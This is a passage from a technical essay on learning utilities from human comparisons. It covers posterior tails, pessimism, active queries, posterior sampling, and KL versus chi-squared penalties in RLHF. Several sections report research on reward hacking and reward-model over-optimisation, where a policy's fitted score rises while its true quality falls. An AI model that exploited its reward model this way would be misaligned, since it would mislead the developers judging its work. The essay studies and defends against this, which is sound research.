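CVaR also needs a reference when the posterior comes from comparisons, because adding a constant to every utility under one hypothesis can move that hypothesis into or out of the tail. Brown and colleagues offer two versions, one that uses a policy's utility directly and one that first subtracts a demonstrator's utility. They tested both in a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs, where the demonstrator had visited only white cells. With all the weight on the tail, the version that subtracted the demonstrator's utility avoided red completely. The other version took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might also have high costs and the longer route crossed more of them.

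These experiments didn't use comparisons, but the method works with samples from any posterior over utilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous states and actions by replacing the linear programme over every state with gradient steps on the policy.

### Using the lower tail as a check

A designer can also train a policy normally and use the lower tail to check it afterwards. Brown and colleagues did this in their Atari experiments with Bayesian REX, which samples utilities from a posterior based on trajectory comparisons. They multiply a policy's average features by each sampled weight vector and sort the resulting utilities. If the posterior is right, there is a 95% chance that the policy's true utility is above the fifth percentile. The check takes little compute because the learner doesn't have to train a new policy for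 each sampled utility.

The idle policy in Beam Rider, for example, had a higher posterior mean utility than the trained policies, but its fifth percentile was about −1,557. If the posterior over its utility was roughly normal, the standard deviation was about 1,000 and the utility had a 46% chance of being below zero. The high mean was therefore very weak evidence that doing nothing was good, and the fifth percentile would have been a clear warning to a designer.

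Such a warning doesn't prove that a policy is bad. The idle policy's range was wide partly because its runs were long, and a good policy that keeps a game going for an unusually long time could have a poor lower tail for the same reason. Brown and colleagues present the bounds as a tool for detecting reward hacking, and in a case like this it makes sense to watch the policy play before rejecting it.

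### What caution costs on average

If the learner's prior and noise model are right, pessimism can't improve average performance, because the Bayes policy already has the highest expected utility. Imad Aouali's doctoral thesis, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, makes this argument for systems such as recommenders, which learn from logs of past actions and their rewards.

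For each situation, Aouali's greedy policy picks the action with the highest posterior mean reward, which is the expected reward given the logged data. Since this is the best choice for every situation and every possible data set, no policy, including any pessimistic one, has a smaller loss on average over situations and data sets. The logs contain rewards instead of comparisons, but the proof doesn't depend on this, so it also applies to a posterior based on comparisons.

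Aouali also ran simulations in which the true parameters came from the prior, and the greedy policy did better on average than the pessimistic one, as the proof requires. But the pessimistic policy was very cautious. It subtracted a multiple of the posterior standard deviation from each action's estimated reward, and for the simulations' ten-dimensional parameters and a confidence level of 95%, Aouali's formula gives a multiple of about 5.2. A smaller penalty would change fewer choices and so would probably reduce the average reward by less. Aouali doesn't reject pessimism in general, and in another chapter of the thesis uses it with estimators that reweight the logged rewards without relying on a prior over them.

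The napkin example shows how this result fits with the theorem by Zhu and colleagues. Suppose the learner has enough napkin comparisons to determine the napkin's weight, but only one answer about the rug. The plug-in policy follows that answer, and so does the Bayes policy if the prior for the rug's weight is standard normal. The pessimistic policy, with v at zero, always goes round.

| True weight of the rug | Average loss, following the answer | Average loss, always going round |
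|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Averaged over the prior | 0.19 | 0.40 |

Zhu and colleagues' example is the top row, where pessimism does better. Aouali's result is about the bottom row, where following the answer has less than half the average loss. The two results are consistent because Zhu and colleagues' theorem is about one particular true utility, while Aouali's thesis averages over all of them.

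The middle row shows that a worst-case guarantee doesn't cover every case. If the person likes the robot to cross the rug, always going round has a loss equal to the full value of the rug, however large that is. Following the single answer never has an average loss above 0.28, whatever the rug's true weight. The pessimistic guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires the comparisons to cover the best policy relative to the reference, and they don't when the best policy crosses the rug.

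Pessimism therefore makes most sense when the designer has reason to think the comparisons cover a good policy. This is plausible if the recordings come from competent people or a system that already works well, since most unusual behaviour is then likely to be worse. It is less plausible if the recordings show mediocre behaviour that the learner is supposed to improve on.

A designer may also prefer pessimism because they don't trust the prior, or because they have to promise that a new policy will be no worse than the current one. Maximising the average doesn't guarantee this, because it allows losses under some utilities in exchange for larger or more probable gains under others. That trade-off is reasonable across many robots and kitchens, but the owner of a single rug may not accept it.

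## Should the learner try what it is uncertain about?

Pessimism suits a learner that will receive no more comparisons. If the learner can still ask for them, it has a reason to try policies it is uncertain about, because the person's answers may improve every later choice.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose again that the safe policy S has utility 1, and the gamble G has utility 3 under H1 (probability 0.6) and −4 under H2. A learner that has to choose at once picks S and gets 1. If it could first find out which hypothesis is true, it would pick G under H1 and S under H2, for an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. Finding out is therefore worth 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 units of utility.

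One ordinary comparison is worth nearly as much. Suppose the person watches one trajectory from each policy and answers according to Bradley–Terry, picking G's trajectory 88% of the time under H1 and 0.7% under H2. If they pick G's, the probability of H1 rises to 99.5% and the learner switches to G. If they pick S's, it falls to 15% and the learner stays with S. Across both possible answers, the learner's final policy has an average utility of 2.04, so the answer is worth 1.04 units even though the person sometimes makes mistakes.

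The posterior mean utility, which is 1 for S and 0.2 for G, does not show this. A learner that treated these averages as the true utilities would assign no value to asking, because the value of asking comes entirely from the spread of the candidate utilities around their average.

Finding something out is useful only if the answer could change the choice, so spread alone isn't enough. If the kitchen robot's spill penalty w is equally likely to be 20 or 30, finding out which gives a full bit of information but doesn't raise the robot's average utility, since it should move slowly either way. If instead w is 6 with probability 0.9 and 36 with probability 0.1, finding out gives less than half a bit but raises the average utility from −9.5 to −8.2.

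If the robot must run G in the person's real kitchen to show them the result, asking lowers that run's average utility from 1 to 0.2. The answer adds 1.04 to the next run, which more than makes up for the loss of 0.8. In a simulator, asking takes only computation and the person's time.

### Choosing which pair to show

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, related two ways of scoring a question. The *expected utility of selection* is the average utility of whichever option the person picks. If they make no mistakes, it is

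EUS(τ₁, τ₂) = E[max(U(τ₁), U(τ₂))],

averaged over the posterior. The *expected posterior utility* is the average utility of the best option available once the learner has heard the answer, which may be neither of the two it showed:

EPU(τ₁, τ₂) = P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) · max_τ E[U(τ) | τ₁ ≻ τ₂] + P(τ₂ ≻ τ₁) · max_τ E[U(τ) | τ₂ ≻ τ₁].

The EPU measures the expected utility of the best option after the person answers a question, but it is slow to compute because every pair requires two searches for the best option, one for each possible answer. The compromise policy C from the earlier example, with utility 2.5 under H1 and 0.5 under H2, shows how the two scores differ.

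| Pair shown | EUS | EPU |
|---|---|---|
| S and G | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| G and C | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| S and C | 1.9 | 2.2 |

An error-free answer about any of these pairs reveals the true hypothesis, so all three pairs have the same EPU. Without asking, the learner would choose C and get 1.7, so each question is worth 0.5. Only the pair S and G has an EUS as high as its EPU, because these are the two policies the learner would choose between after hearing the answer.

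This works in general. The learner can take any pair and replace each option with the best choice given that the person preferred that option. The new pair's EUS is at least as high as the old pair's EPU, because the person can always pick the option the learner would have chosen for them. No pair's EUS exceeds its own EPU, so the highest EUS equals the highest EPU, and the learner can find a best question by maximising EUS, which is simpler. For larger sets of options, EUS has diminishing returns, so adding one good option at a time gives a nearly optimal set. Viappiani and Boutilier also prove worst-case guarantees for people who make mistakes.

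The best question is therefore also the best pair of options to offer. Viappiani and Boutilier's *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* has the subtitle "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!" But the result covers only one question ahead, and it counts only the utility of the option the person picks. It leaves out the lower utility of the worse option, which matters when a robot has to carry out both in a real kitchen.

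### From recommendations to robots

The method that preceded *APRIL* fitted a single weight vector to the rankings. It gave zero weight to any combination of sensor and motor readings that the robot had never produced, so the fitted utility gave the robot no reason to look for new ones. In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues instead scored candidate trajectories by their expected utility of selection. Some of the weight vectors that fit the rankings put a candidate above the best demonstration so far, and others put it below. The candidate's score combines its average utility over the first group with the best demonstration's average utility over the second.

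Averaging over such regions is slow when there are many weights, so *APRIL* represents each region by one central weight vector, found with a support vector machine, and uses the machine's margin as a rough guide to the region's probability. Akrour and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random points with a hidden linear utility. It worked well with 10 features, but its advantage over showing points at random disappeared as the number of features rose towards 100.

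Inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstration, found the best policy by its second iteration on the cancer-treatment task and after about seven on the car task. *APRIL* took 15 iterations to match it on both. Fifteen one-bit answers could therefore replace an expert's demonstration on these tasks. But the experiments on these tasks didn't include a version of *APRIL* that chose its demonstrations at random, so we can't tell how much *APRIL*'s way of choosing them helped.

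*Programming by Feedback* kept the same score but averaged it over a full posterior that allowed for the person's mistakes. In its ridge noise model, the person never errs when the two utilities differ by more than M. Akrour and colleagues proved that mistakes can lower a pair's expected utility of selection by at most about M/20. The loss is largest when the utilities differ by 0.28M, where the person is wrong 18% of the time. The method therefore ignored mistakes when choosing a question and allowed for them only when updating the posterior.

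To find a promising policy, the program draws one utility from the posterior and optimises a policy for it. It then averages all the utilities under which this policy would beat the best demonstration so far, optimises a new policy for that average, and repeats. Each step is an ordinary optimisation against an average utility, and no step lowers the expected utility of selection.

| Task | Comparisons needed |
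|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 |
| Bringing a small humanoid robot to a target pose, 13 states | 10 |
| The same, 20 states | 24 |
| Balancing a bicycle | 15 |
| Moving around a 25-cell grid | 30 |

These numbers depend heavily on the features. The pole task had only nine features, one centred close to the balanced position, and the program soon gave that one the highest weight. On the grid, each feature was the time spent in one cell, with no information about which cells were neighbours, and Akrour and colleagues blame this for the slow learning.

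They also varied how much the program trusted the user. The simulated user stopped making mistakes at a lead of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, while the program assumed either the correct value or a higher one. On the grid, the more the program underrated the user, the more mistakes the user made. Akrour and colleagues attribute this to a vicious circle in which a program that gives each answer little weight learns slowly, so it keeps showing poor demonstrations that are hard to tell apart, and the user gets more of them wrong. They didn't test a program that overrated the user, which under the ridge model could rule out the true utility after one mistake. The finding therefore supports estimating the user's competence accurately, but it doesn't show that more trust is always better.

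### Questions that only seek information

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) keeps a posterior over the policy the expert has in mind instead of over utilities. The expert compares short runs of two policies that start from the same state. One of the paper's two query methods looks for runs on which policies drawn from the posterior disagree, and the other looks for the question whose answer should change the posterior most. On four benchmark problems, choosing questions actively could be much more efficient than choosing them at random. Akrour and colleagues report that this approach needed about 15 questions for the pole and 20 for the bicycle, compared with 2 and 15 for their own method. The comparison is loose because Akrour and colleagues' simulated user judged much longer demonstrations.

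Christiano and colleagues used a similar criterion, ensemble disagreement, which selects pairs for which the networks predict different answers. Such criteria measure how much the learner would find out, but not whether it would then act differently. The question of whether w is 20 or 30 would score highly, although the robot should move slowly in both cases. This may be one reason why choosing questions by disagreement sometimes did worse than choosing them at random, but the networks' crude uncertainty estimates could also explain it.

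### Two draws from the posterior

*Dueling Posterior Sampling* explores without scoring questions at all. Novoseller and colleagues keep one posterior over the transition rule and another over the step utilities, and repeat four steps:

1. Draw a transition rule and a utility from the posteriors, and compute the policy that is optimal for them. Do this twice, independently.
2. Run each policy once.
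3. Ask the person which of the two trajectories is better.
4. Update both posteriors.

The method runs each policy with the probability that it is the best. In the S and G example, a draw gives G with probability 0.6 and S with probability 0.4, so 48% of the iterations compare S with G. The learner learns nothing from the rest, which run the same policy twice. Once H1 has a probability of 99.5%, both draws give G 99% of the time, so exploration fades automatically.

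Sampling also solves the kitchen rug problem. Direct crossings leave the rug's weight unknown, so some draws set it low enough that the robot takes a detour, and the person can then compare the detour with a direct crossing. Novoseller and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that the sampled policies converge to the best one. If the learner stopped trying an action, that action's utility would remain uncertain, and eventually a draw would make it look good enough to try.

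Their main theorem is about *regret*, the total utility lost compared with always running the best policy, counting both runs in each iteration. With S states, A actions and T steps in total, the expected regret grows at a rate of

S · √(2AT log A).

The average loss per step shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof bounds the ratio of the squared loss from a run to the information the run gives about which policy is best. The total information to be gained is also limited, so the losses can't stay high. This was the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning.

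The guarantee is of little use for small numbers of comparisons. It is asymptotic, and it assumes the linear noise model, in which the utilities of two trajectories never differ by more than half a unit. With six states, two actions and 50-step trajectories, the formula gives about 10√T, which is smaller than the largest possible loss only after a million steps, or 10,000 comparisons.

The experiments are more encouraging. On RiverSwim, random decision processes and the underpowered car, Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly beat an earlier method that explores by sometimes acting at random. It was also competitive with a version of posterior sampling that received the true reward at every step. RiverSwim has six states in a row, with a small reward that is easy to find and a much better one that the learner reaches only by persistently choosing the other action. Most versions did better on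 this task with slightly noisy answers than with nearly perfect ones, because nearly perfect answers made it harder for the learner to leave the small reward.

### Optimism

An optimistic learner scores each policy by the highest utility it could still plausibly have, then runs the policy with the highest score. If H1 had a probability of 1% but was still in the set of plausible utilities, an optimistic learner would try G at once. Dueling Posterior Sampling would include G in only about 2% of its iterations.

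Like pessimism, optimism needs a reference when the data are comparisons. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, therefore maximise a policy's estimated advantage over a reference policy, minus penalties for fitting the comparisons badly and for inconsistent value estimates. They prove, without assuming that the utility is linear, that a number of comparisons proportional to H³/ε² is enough to come within ε of the best policy over H steps. The number also grows with the complexity of the models and with how hard it is for a single data set to cover all the policies.

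The algorithm searches over utilities and policies together, and the paper gives a small example to show why. In it, a run has two steps, and only the second action, a or b, affects the run's total utility. There are two candidate utility functions.

| | Total utility under R1 (true) | Total utility under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run ending in a | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Run ending in b | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A learner that has only tried b can't tell the two candidates apart, because both give b a total of 0.39. If its fitting procedure happens to return R2, b looks best, so the learner keeps running b, gains no new evidence, and loses 0.01 on every run. This happens even if it is optimistic about everything other than the fitted utility. The learner in this example observes the total utility of each run, but comparisons wouldn't help, because it would only be comparing b with b.

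Averaging over the posterior doesn't reliably solve the problem. If R2 has a probability above one half, b also has the higher posterior mean utility, and a learner that always runs the Bayes policy never tries a. An optimistic learner tries a because it could be worth 0.40, and a learner that uses posterior sampling tries it as soon as it draws R1. The loss here is tiny, but a learner could miss a much better action in the same way.

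The drawback of optimism is that it takes more computation. Posterior sampling solves only two ordinary planning problems per question, while an optimistic learner must also search over all plausible utilities. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* left one optimistic method out of its image-generation experiments because the method's confidence sets grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

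### Exploring with one policy and delivering another

Regret counts every run, which makes sense if each run affects a real patient or a real kitchen. A designer who trains in a simulator may care only about the final policy. Its shortfall from the best policy is called *simple regret*, and a learner minimising it can try bad policies freely as long as they are informative.

The designer therefore need not deliver the policy that gathers information. Exploration should use the whole posterior, but the designer needs only its mean to choose the final policy. In the example with S, G and C, Dueling Posterior Sampling never runs C, because C isn't the best policy under either hypothesis. But if the designer had to choose before the first answer, C would be the right policy to deliver, with an average utility of 1.7. The policy for the most probable hypothesis would give 0.2, and the policy for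 one random draw would give 0.52 on average. These differences disappear as the answers show which hypothesis is true, but they matter when the learner can ask only a few questions.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* separates exploration from the choice of the final policy. Its algorithm builds a posterior from an existing set of N comparisons, explores for K further iterations with two draws in each, and returns the policy that is optimal for the most probable model. For a fixed N, the bound on its simple regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The bound also shrinks exponentially as N grows, provided the person who made the original comparisons was competent. The exponential decrease is hard to believe without an assumption about what those comparisons cover, because the learner could not find out about the rug from any number of napkin comparisons.

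For each draw, the practical version randomly keeps about 75% of the new answers and 60% of the old ones, adds noise to the prior, and finds the best fit. After the last question, it makes one more draw this way and delivers the policy for it, so the experiments didn't test delivering the policy for the most probable model or for the mean. In five runs each on RiverSwim and the car task, starting from 1,000 old comparisons, it had lower regret than Dueling Posterior Sampling and an optimistic method. Only the comparison with Dueling Posterior Sampling is fair, because the optimistic method started without the old comparisons.

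*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the separation further. It trains ensembles to predict step utilities, the robot's movements and long-run value. While the person is still answering questions, a planner simulates many sequences of actions and scores each by its predicted utility plus a bonus for uncertainty in all three predictions. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. The method also favours comparisons between segments with high predicted utility and high uncertainty. Once the budget of questions runs out, a separately trained policy takes over. This policy maximises the average predicted value, with no bonus for uncertainty in the ensembles.

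Nabail and colleagues tested their full method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with simulated answers. Its average success rate was 76.1%, compared with 61.6% and 60.8% for two methods that don't plan ahead. They also tested it with parts switched off.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertain utility | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertain long-run value | 74.3% |
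| No bonus for uncertain movements | 69.8% |
| No optimistic choice of comparisons | 69.3% |
| None of these four parts | 62.6% |

Using uncertainty about the utility seems to have helped mainly in choosing which questions to ask. Adding a bonus for that uncertainty during planning gained only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance with five runs per task. On the harder tasks, questions chosen optimistically also did better than questions chosen by disagreement or entropy, as one would expect if information about good behaviour is more useful than information in general. The success rates are averaged over all of training, so they mostly measure how fast the learner improves and are a weaker measure of how good the final policy is.

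### When random behaviour explores enough

Not every learner needs a bonus for uncertainty or a score for questions. Wirth and colleagues used neither in their 2016 experiments. Their policies started out very random and slowly became less so, and this variation alone produced trajectories different enough to compare.

This was possible partly because the robot produced far more trajectories than the person compared, which is practical only when runs take few resources. Novoseller and colleagues point out that methods designed to ask few questions usually assume the learner can run many simulations between them, whereas their own method is meant for settings where a run takes as many resources as an answer. The simulated person also never made a mistake, so they correctly preferred even small accidental improvements.

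Most importantly, random variation has to produce some better behaviour for the person to prefer. On a bicycle, a small random change can keep the rider up a little longer, and the next policy can build on that. But if a task gives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, with two options each time, a random learner succeeds about once in a million runs, and until then the person has nothing better to choose. RiverSwim is a milder example. The method that explored with random actions did much worse there than Dueling Posterior Sampling, although the two also differ in how they assign credit to individual steps.

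## Does staying close to a known policy make the uncertainty unimportant?

A language model that picked words at random would almost never write anything worth comparing, so developers start preference training from a model that already writes well. They usually penalise the policy for moving away from this starting model, called the reference policy. The penalty stops the optimiser from putting all the probability on one response whose utility is overestimated. If the penalty is strong enough, it can be safe to use the best-fit utility without accounting for its uncertainty, but a strong penalty also limits how much the policy can improve.

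### The Kullback–Leibler penalty

The usual penalty is based on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For a given prompt, it compares the probabilities that the new policy π and the reference policy π₀ give to each response a:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a) · ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the new policy always gives one response, and the reference gives that response with probability p, the KL is ln(1/p). This is 0.7 when p is one half and 9.2 when p is 1 in 10,000. The optimiser then maximises

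E_π[U(a)] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π₀).

A small η keeps the policy close to the reference, and a large η almost removes the penalty.

The best policy has a simple form. Let Z = Σₐ π₀(a) · exp(ηU(a)), and define

π_U(a) = π₀(a) · exp(ηU(a)) / Z.

Solving this for U(a) and substituting it into the objective gives

(1/η) · ln Z − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_U).

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL is never negative, so π = π_U is optimal. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(ηU) and rescales the results to add up to one.

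The penalty compares two known policies and doesn't depend on the person's utility, so averaging over the posterior leaves it unchanged. The Bayes policy is therefore proportional to π₀ · exp(ηŪ), where Ū is the posterior mean utility. Suppose η is 1 and the reference picks the safe policy S half the time and the gamble G the other half. S has a mean utility of 1 and G has 0.2, so the Bayes policy picks S 69% of the time, for an average utility of 0.75. A learner that optimises for the most probable hypothesis picks G 88% of the time and gets 0.30, which is worse than the reference's 0.60.

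With a KL penalty, the scale of the utility also matters, because halving every utility has the same effect as halving η. In the earlier example with 100 features, the posterior mean was half the best fit in every direction, so without a penalty both led to the same policy. With the penalty, the posterior mean would keep the robot closer to the reference policy than the best fit would.

### When the best fit is good enough

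Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, studied a learner that does not account for its uncertainty about the utility. In each round, it draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and receives a comparison of the two. It then refits the utility by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that is optimal for the new fit under the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues call this greedy because it uses neither optimism nor pessimism.

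The proof assumes that every utility lies between 0 and 1. Then exp(ηU) lies between 1 and exp(η), and so does Z, which is an average of such values. Whatever the true utility is, the optimal policy therefore gives each response between exp(−η) and exp(η) times as often as the reference does. Comparisons of the reference's responses thus give some coverage of every policy that could be optimal. Without a penalty there is no such limit, since the best policy might always give a response that the reference almost never gives.

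The penalty also makes small errors less harmful. If the fitted utility is Û, the loss in the penalised objective is at most

η · E[(Û − U)²],

where the average is over responses from a policy that is optimal for some mixture of Û and U. An error of 0.1 on every response therefore loses at most 0.01η. Without a penalty, errors of 0.1 in opposite directions on two responses could lose almost 0.2, by reversing their order.

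Wu and colleagues combine these facts to bound the regret after T rounds. It grows at most in proportion to

exp(η) · d · ln(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate utility functions, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and d measures how often new comparisons can still be informative. Regret that grows with the logarithm of T is much better than the √T that is usual without a penalty. For a fixed set of comparisons, the greedy policy comes within ε of the penalised optimum once their number reaches

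6η · exp(2η + 1) · C · ln(N/δ) / ε.

C measures how well the comparisons cover pairs of the reference's responses, and equals 1 if the reference produced all the compared responses. Methods that use optimism or pessimism achieve the same dependence on T and ε, but they need confidence bounds, which are often impractical to construct for large models.

The bounds get much worse as the penalty weakens.

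| η | Largest factor by which a response's probability can change | 6η · exp(2η + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 120 |
| 5 | 148 | 1.8 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 79 billion |

The simulations covered only the top row. They used η = 1, six possible responses and utilities with five-dimensional features, and the learner could keep asking questions. Greedy learning had slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods, but its regret grew at a similar rate. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor exp(η) is necessary.

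Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 is also a strong assumption. Under Bradley–Terry, it means the person never has more than a 73% chance of picking the better response. If utilities can differ by 5, the largest factor becomes exp(5η), which is about 148 when η is 1.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The greedy result concerns the penalised objective, so it doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' proof that the plug-in policy can keep failing. Suppose the reference robot goes round the rug once in every 10,000 kitchen crossings, and going round is 1 unit better than going over it. With η = 1, a robot with the correct utility estimate would go round only 2.7 times in 10,000. A robot whose estimate wrongly favoured going over the rug by 1 unit would go round even less often. The mistake does almost no harm only because the penalty keeps both robots close to the reference robot's behaviour.

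With η = 10, the robot with the correct utility would go round 69% of the time and the robot with the mistaken utility almost never would, so the mistake would lose about 0.7 units. The theorem rules out a loss this large only with an enormous number of comparisons. As η grows without limit, both the penalty and the guarantee disappear.

The coverage term C also matters. If the reference policy goes round half the time, but the comparisons come from elsewhere and rarely test the rug, C is very large. Even with η = 1, the robot should go round 73% of the time, but the mistaken robot does so only 27%. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable under a KL penalty.

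A designer who cares only about utility, not the penalty, therefore faces a trade-off. The penalised optimum falls short of the best policy π* by at most KL(π*‖π₀)/η, so a weaker penalty (larger η) reduces this shortfall but increases the factor exp(η). *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) converts the greedy regret bound into one for the unpenalised objective, using the largest divergence between any allowed policy and the reference.

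*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives a more favourable result for designers who only want the single best response. It assumes that the best response to each prompt leads all the others by some minimum margin, under every utility the learner considers. If the reference policy generates the comparisons, the expected loss from using the top-scoring response shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, so a greedy learner can identify the best response long before it estimates all the probabilities accurately. But the rate depends on how often the reference policy produces the comparisons that matter. In the rug example, only about one pair in 5,000 would include a detour.

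### True utility rises, then falls

A weak penalty is more dangerous when the fitted utility overrates something rare. Suppose the reference policy gives a nonsensical response once in 10,000 responses, and none of the comparisons included it. The fitted utility is wrongly 1 for this response and 0 for every other. With η = 1, the trained policy gives the nonsensical response 2.7 times in 10,000, but with η = 10 it does so 69% of the time. Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when further training raises the fitted utility but lowers the true one.

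Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully. Human answers were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the person. They trained smaller models on its comparisons, optimised policies against those models, and scored the results with the large one. Writing d for √KL, they found that the true score followed

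d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the fitted model. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest fitted utility, which gives a KL of about ln n − (n − 1)/n. Its true score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

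Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true score mainly to responses unlike the ones the fitted model was trained on, where its errors are larger. The optimiser's curse in its simplest form can't explain the fall, because if the fitted utility were the true one plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher fitted score would still mean a higher true score on average.

They also tried different KL penalties during reinforcement learning. The penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given KL the true score was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

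Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve used for reinforcement learning to methods that train no separate utility model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a medical model trained on rubric scores instead of comparisons reached its best true score, 31.2%, at about step 240. Its true score then fell while its training score kept rising, to 72%. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that fresh comparisons reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and that the benefit levelled off after about three rounds of retraining.

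A small KL on a training log can be misleading because it may be an average per token (a word or part of one), and small differences per token add up over a long response. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. If that were the KL of complete responses, accuracy would have changed by less than 10 percentage points. The logged KL was therefore probably a per-token average, although chance may also explain part of the drop.

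How far a policy can safely move depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the utilities of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. A policy with a KL of K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations over the reference. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of these is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

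√min(K, ln M).

They tested this using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the person and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score grew almost exactly in line with √ln M, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 for error-free answers and about 0.95 for noisy ones. Growth in proportion to ln M fitted nearly as well, so the precise formula is less certain than the slow growth. Results were similar for best-of-n sampling and for the KL-optimal policy π₀ · exp(ηU), which they approximated by reweighting samples.

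By this rule, 500 times as many comparisons justify about 6.2 more units of KL. Each extra unit needs about 2.7 times as much data, which fits well with the exponential factor in the greedy bounds. But the experiments used no human answers and trained no policies by reinforcement learning.

Policies with the same KL can also differ in quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three utility models using best-of-n sampling, at KL values from 0 to 5. Responses chosen by the standard Bradley–Terry model had the highest fitted scores but the lowest true scores. The Bayesian version did best, but it also had a different model structure, so its use of uncertainty may not be the reason.

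### Can distance stand in for uncertainty?

A KL penalty can't replace shrinkage. In the earlier example, policy B had the higher estimate but policy A had the higher posterior mean, because B's estimate was much noisier. If the reference picks each half the time, a learner that uses the best fit favours B for every value of η. A stronger penalty brings the two probabilities closer together but never makes A more likely than B, because the penalty depends only on how often the reference picks each option, which is the same for both.

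The KL penalty works better when the compared responses came from the reference policy, because the responses it rarely gives then also appear in the fewest comparisons. Even so, as responses get rarer, KL grows more slowly than the error in their scores. Suppose the learner scores each response separately. A response with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in a hundredth as many comparisons as one with a probability of 1 in 100, so the error in its score is about ten times as large. But the KL of a policy that always gives the rarer response is only twice as large, at 9.2 compared with 4.6.

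The *chi-squared divergence*,

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1,

matches the errors better. Its square root is about 100 for a policy that always gives the rarer response and about 10 for the other. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, show why this works. If the fitted utility's errors have standard deviation σ across the reference's responses, a policy's true gain over the reference is at least

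predicted gain − σ · √χ²(π‖π₀).

No better guarantee is possible if σ is all the learner knows about the errors. The guarantee is a pessimistic score because it assumes the worst errors of that size.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) had already argued, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, that the KL penalty is too weak and that a chi-squared penalty amounts to implicit pessimism. With utilities between 0 and 1, a chi-squared penalty lets a response become at most about 1 + η times as likely, compared with exp(η) under KL. With η = 10, the nonsensical response would then appear 0.11% of the time instead of 69%. They prove that their method does nearly as well as any policy the reference covers, even if the reference covers other policies poorly. The method needs only a one-line change to direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without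 fitting a separate utility.

Huang and colleagues can call a KL penalty insufficient while Wu and colleagues call greedy learning efficient because the first group's guarantee is for plain utility and the second's is for the penalised objective. Huang and colleagues also give an example in which every KL penalty is either too weak to prevent over-optimisation or too strong to allow much improvement.

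Neither divergence accounts for what the learner can infer from shared features. In the napkin example, the learner could accurately score the option of going round with a napkin without ever seeing it compared. A penalty based on how rarely the reference policy chose that option would still discourage it.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance in a space of features instead. The features come from their utility model, which is trained to compress each response by keeping what predicts people's preferences and discarding the rest. When a policy exploited the fitted utility, its responses were outliers in this space. They therefore penalise each response's *Mahalanobis distance* from the reference policy's responses, which is greater for departures in directions where those responses vary little. They state that this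 is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the same space.

The connection is plausible, because the penalty in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic score is also a Mahalanobis distance, computed with the covariance of feature differences between compared trajectories. If both responses in every comparison are independent draws from the reference, that covariance is twice the covariance of the reference's responses, so the two distances agree up to a constant factor. If the comparisons come from elsewhere, a response can be close to the reference's usual behaviour and still be poorly tested. The compression may also discard a feature that no comparison tested, because such a feature doesn't help to predict the answers, and the penalty would then miss any change in it.

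### Matching the penalty to the errors

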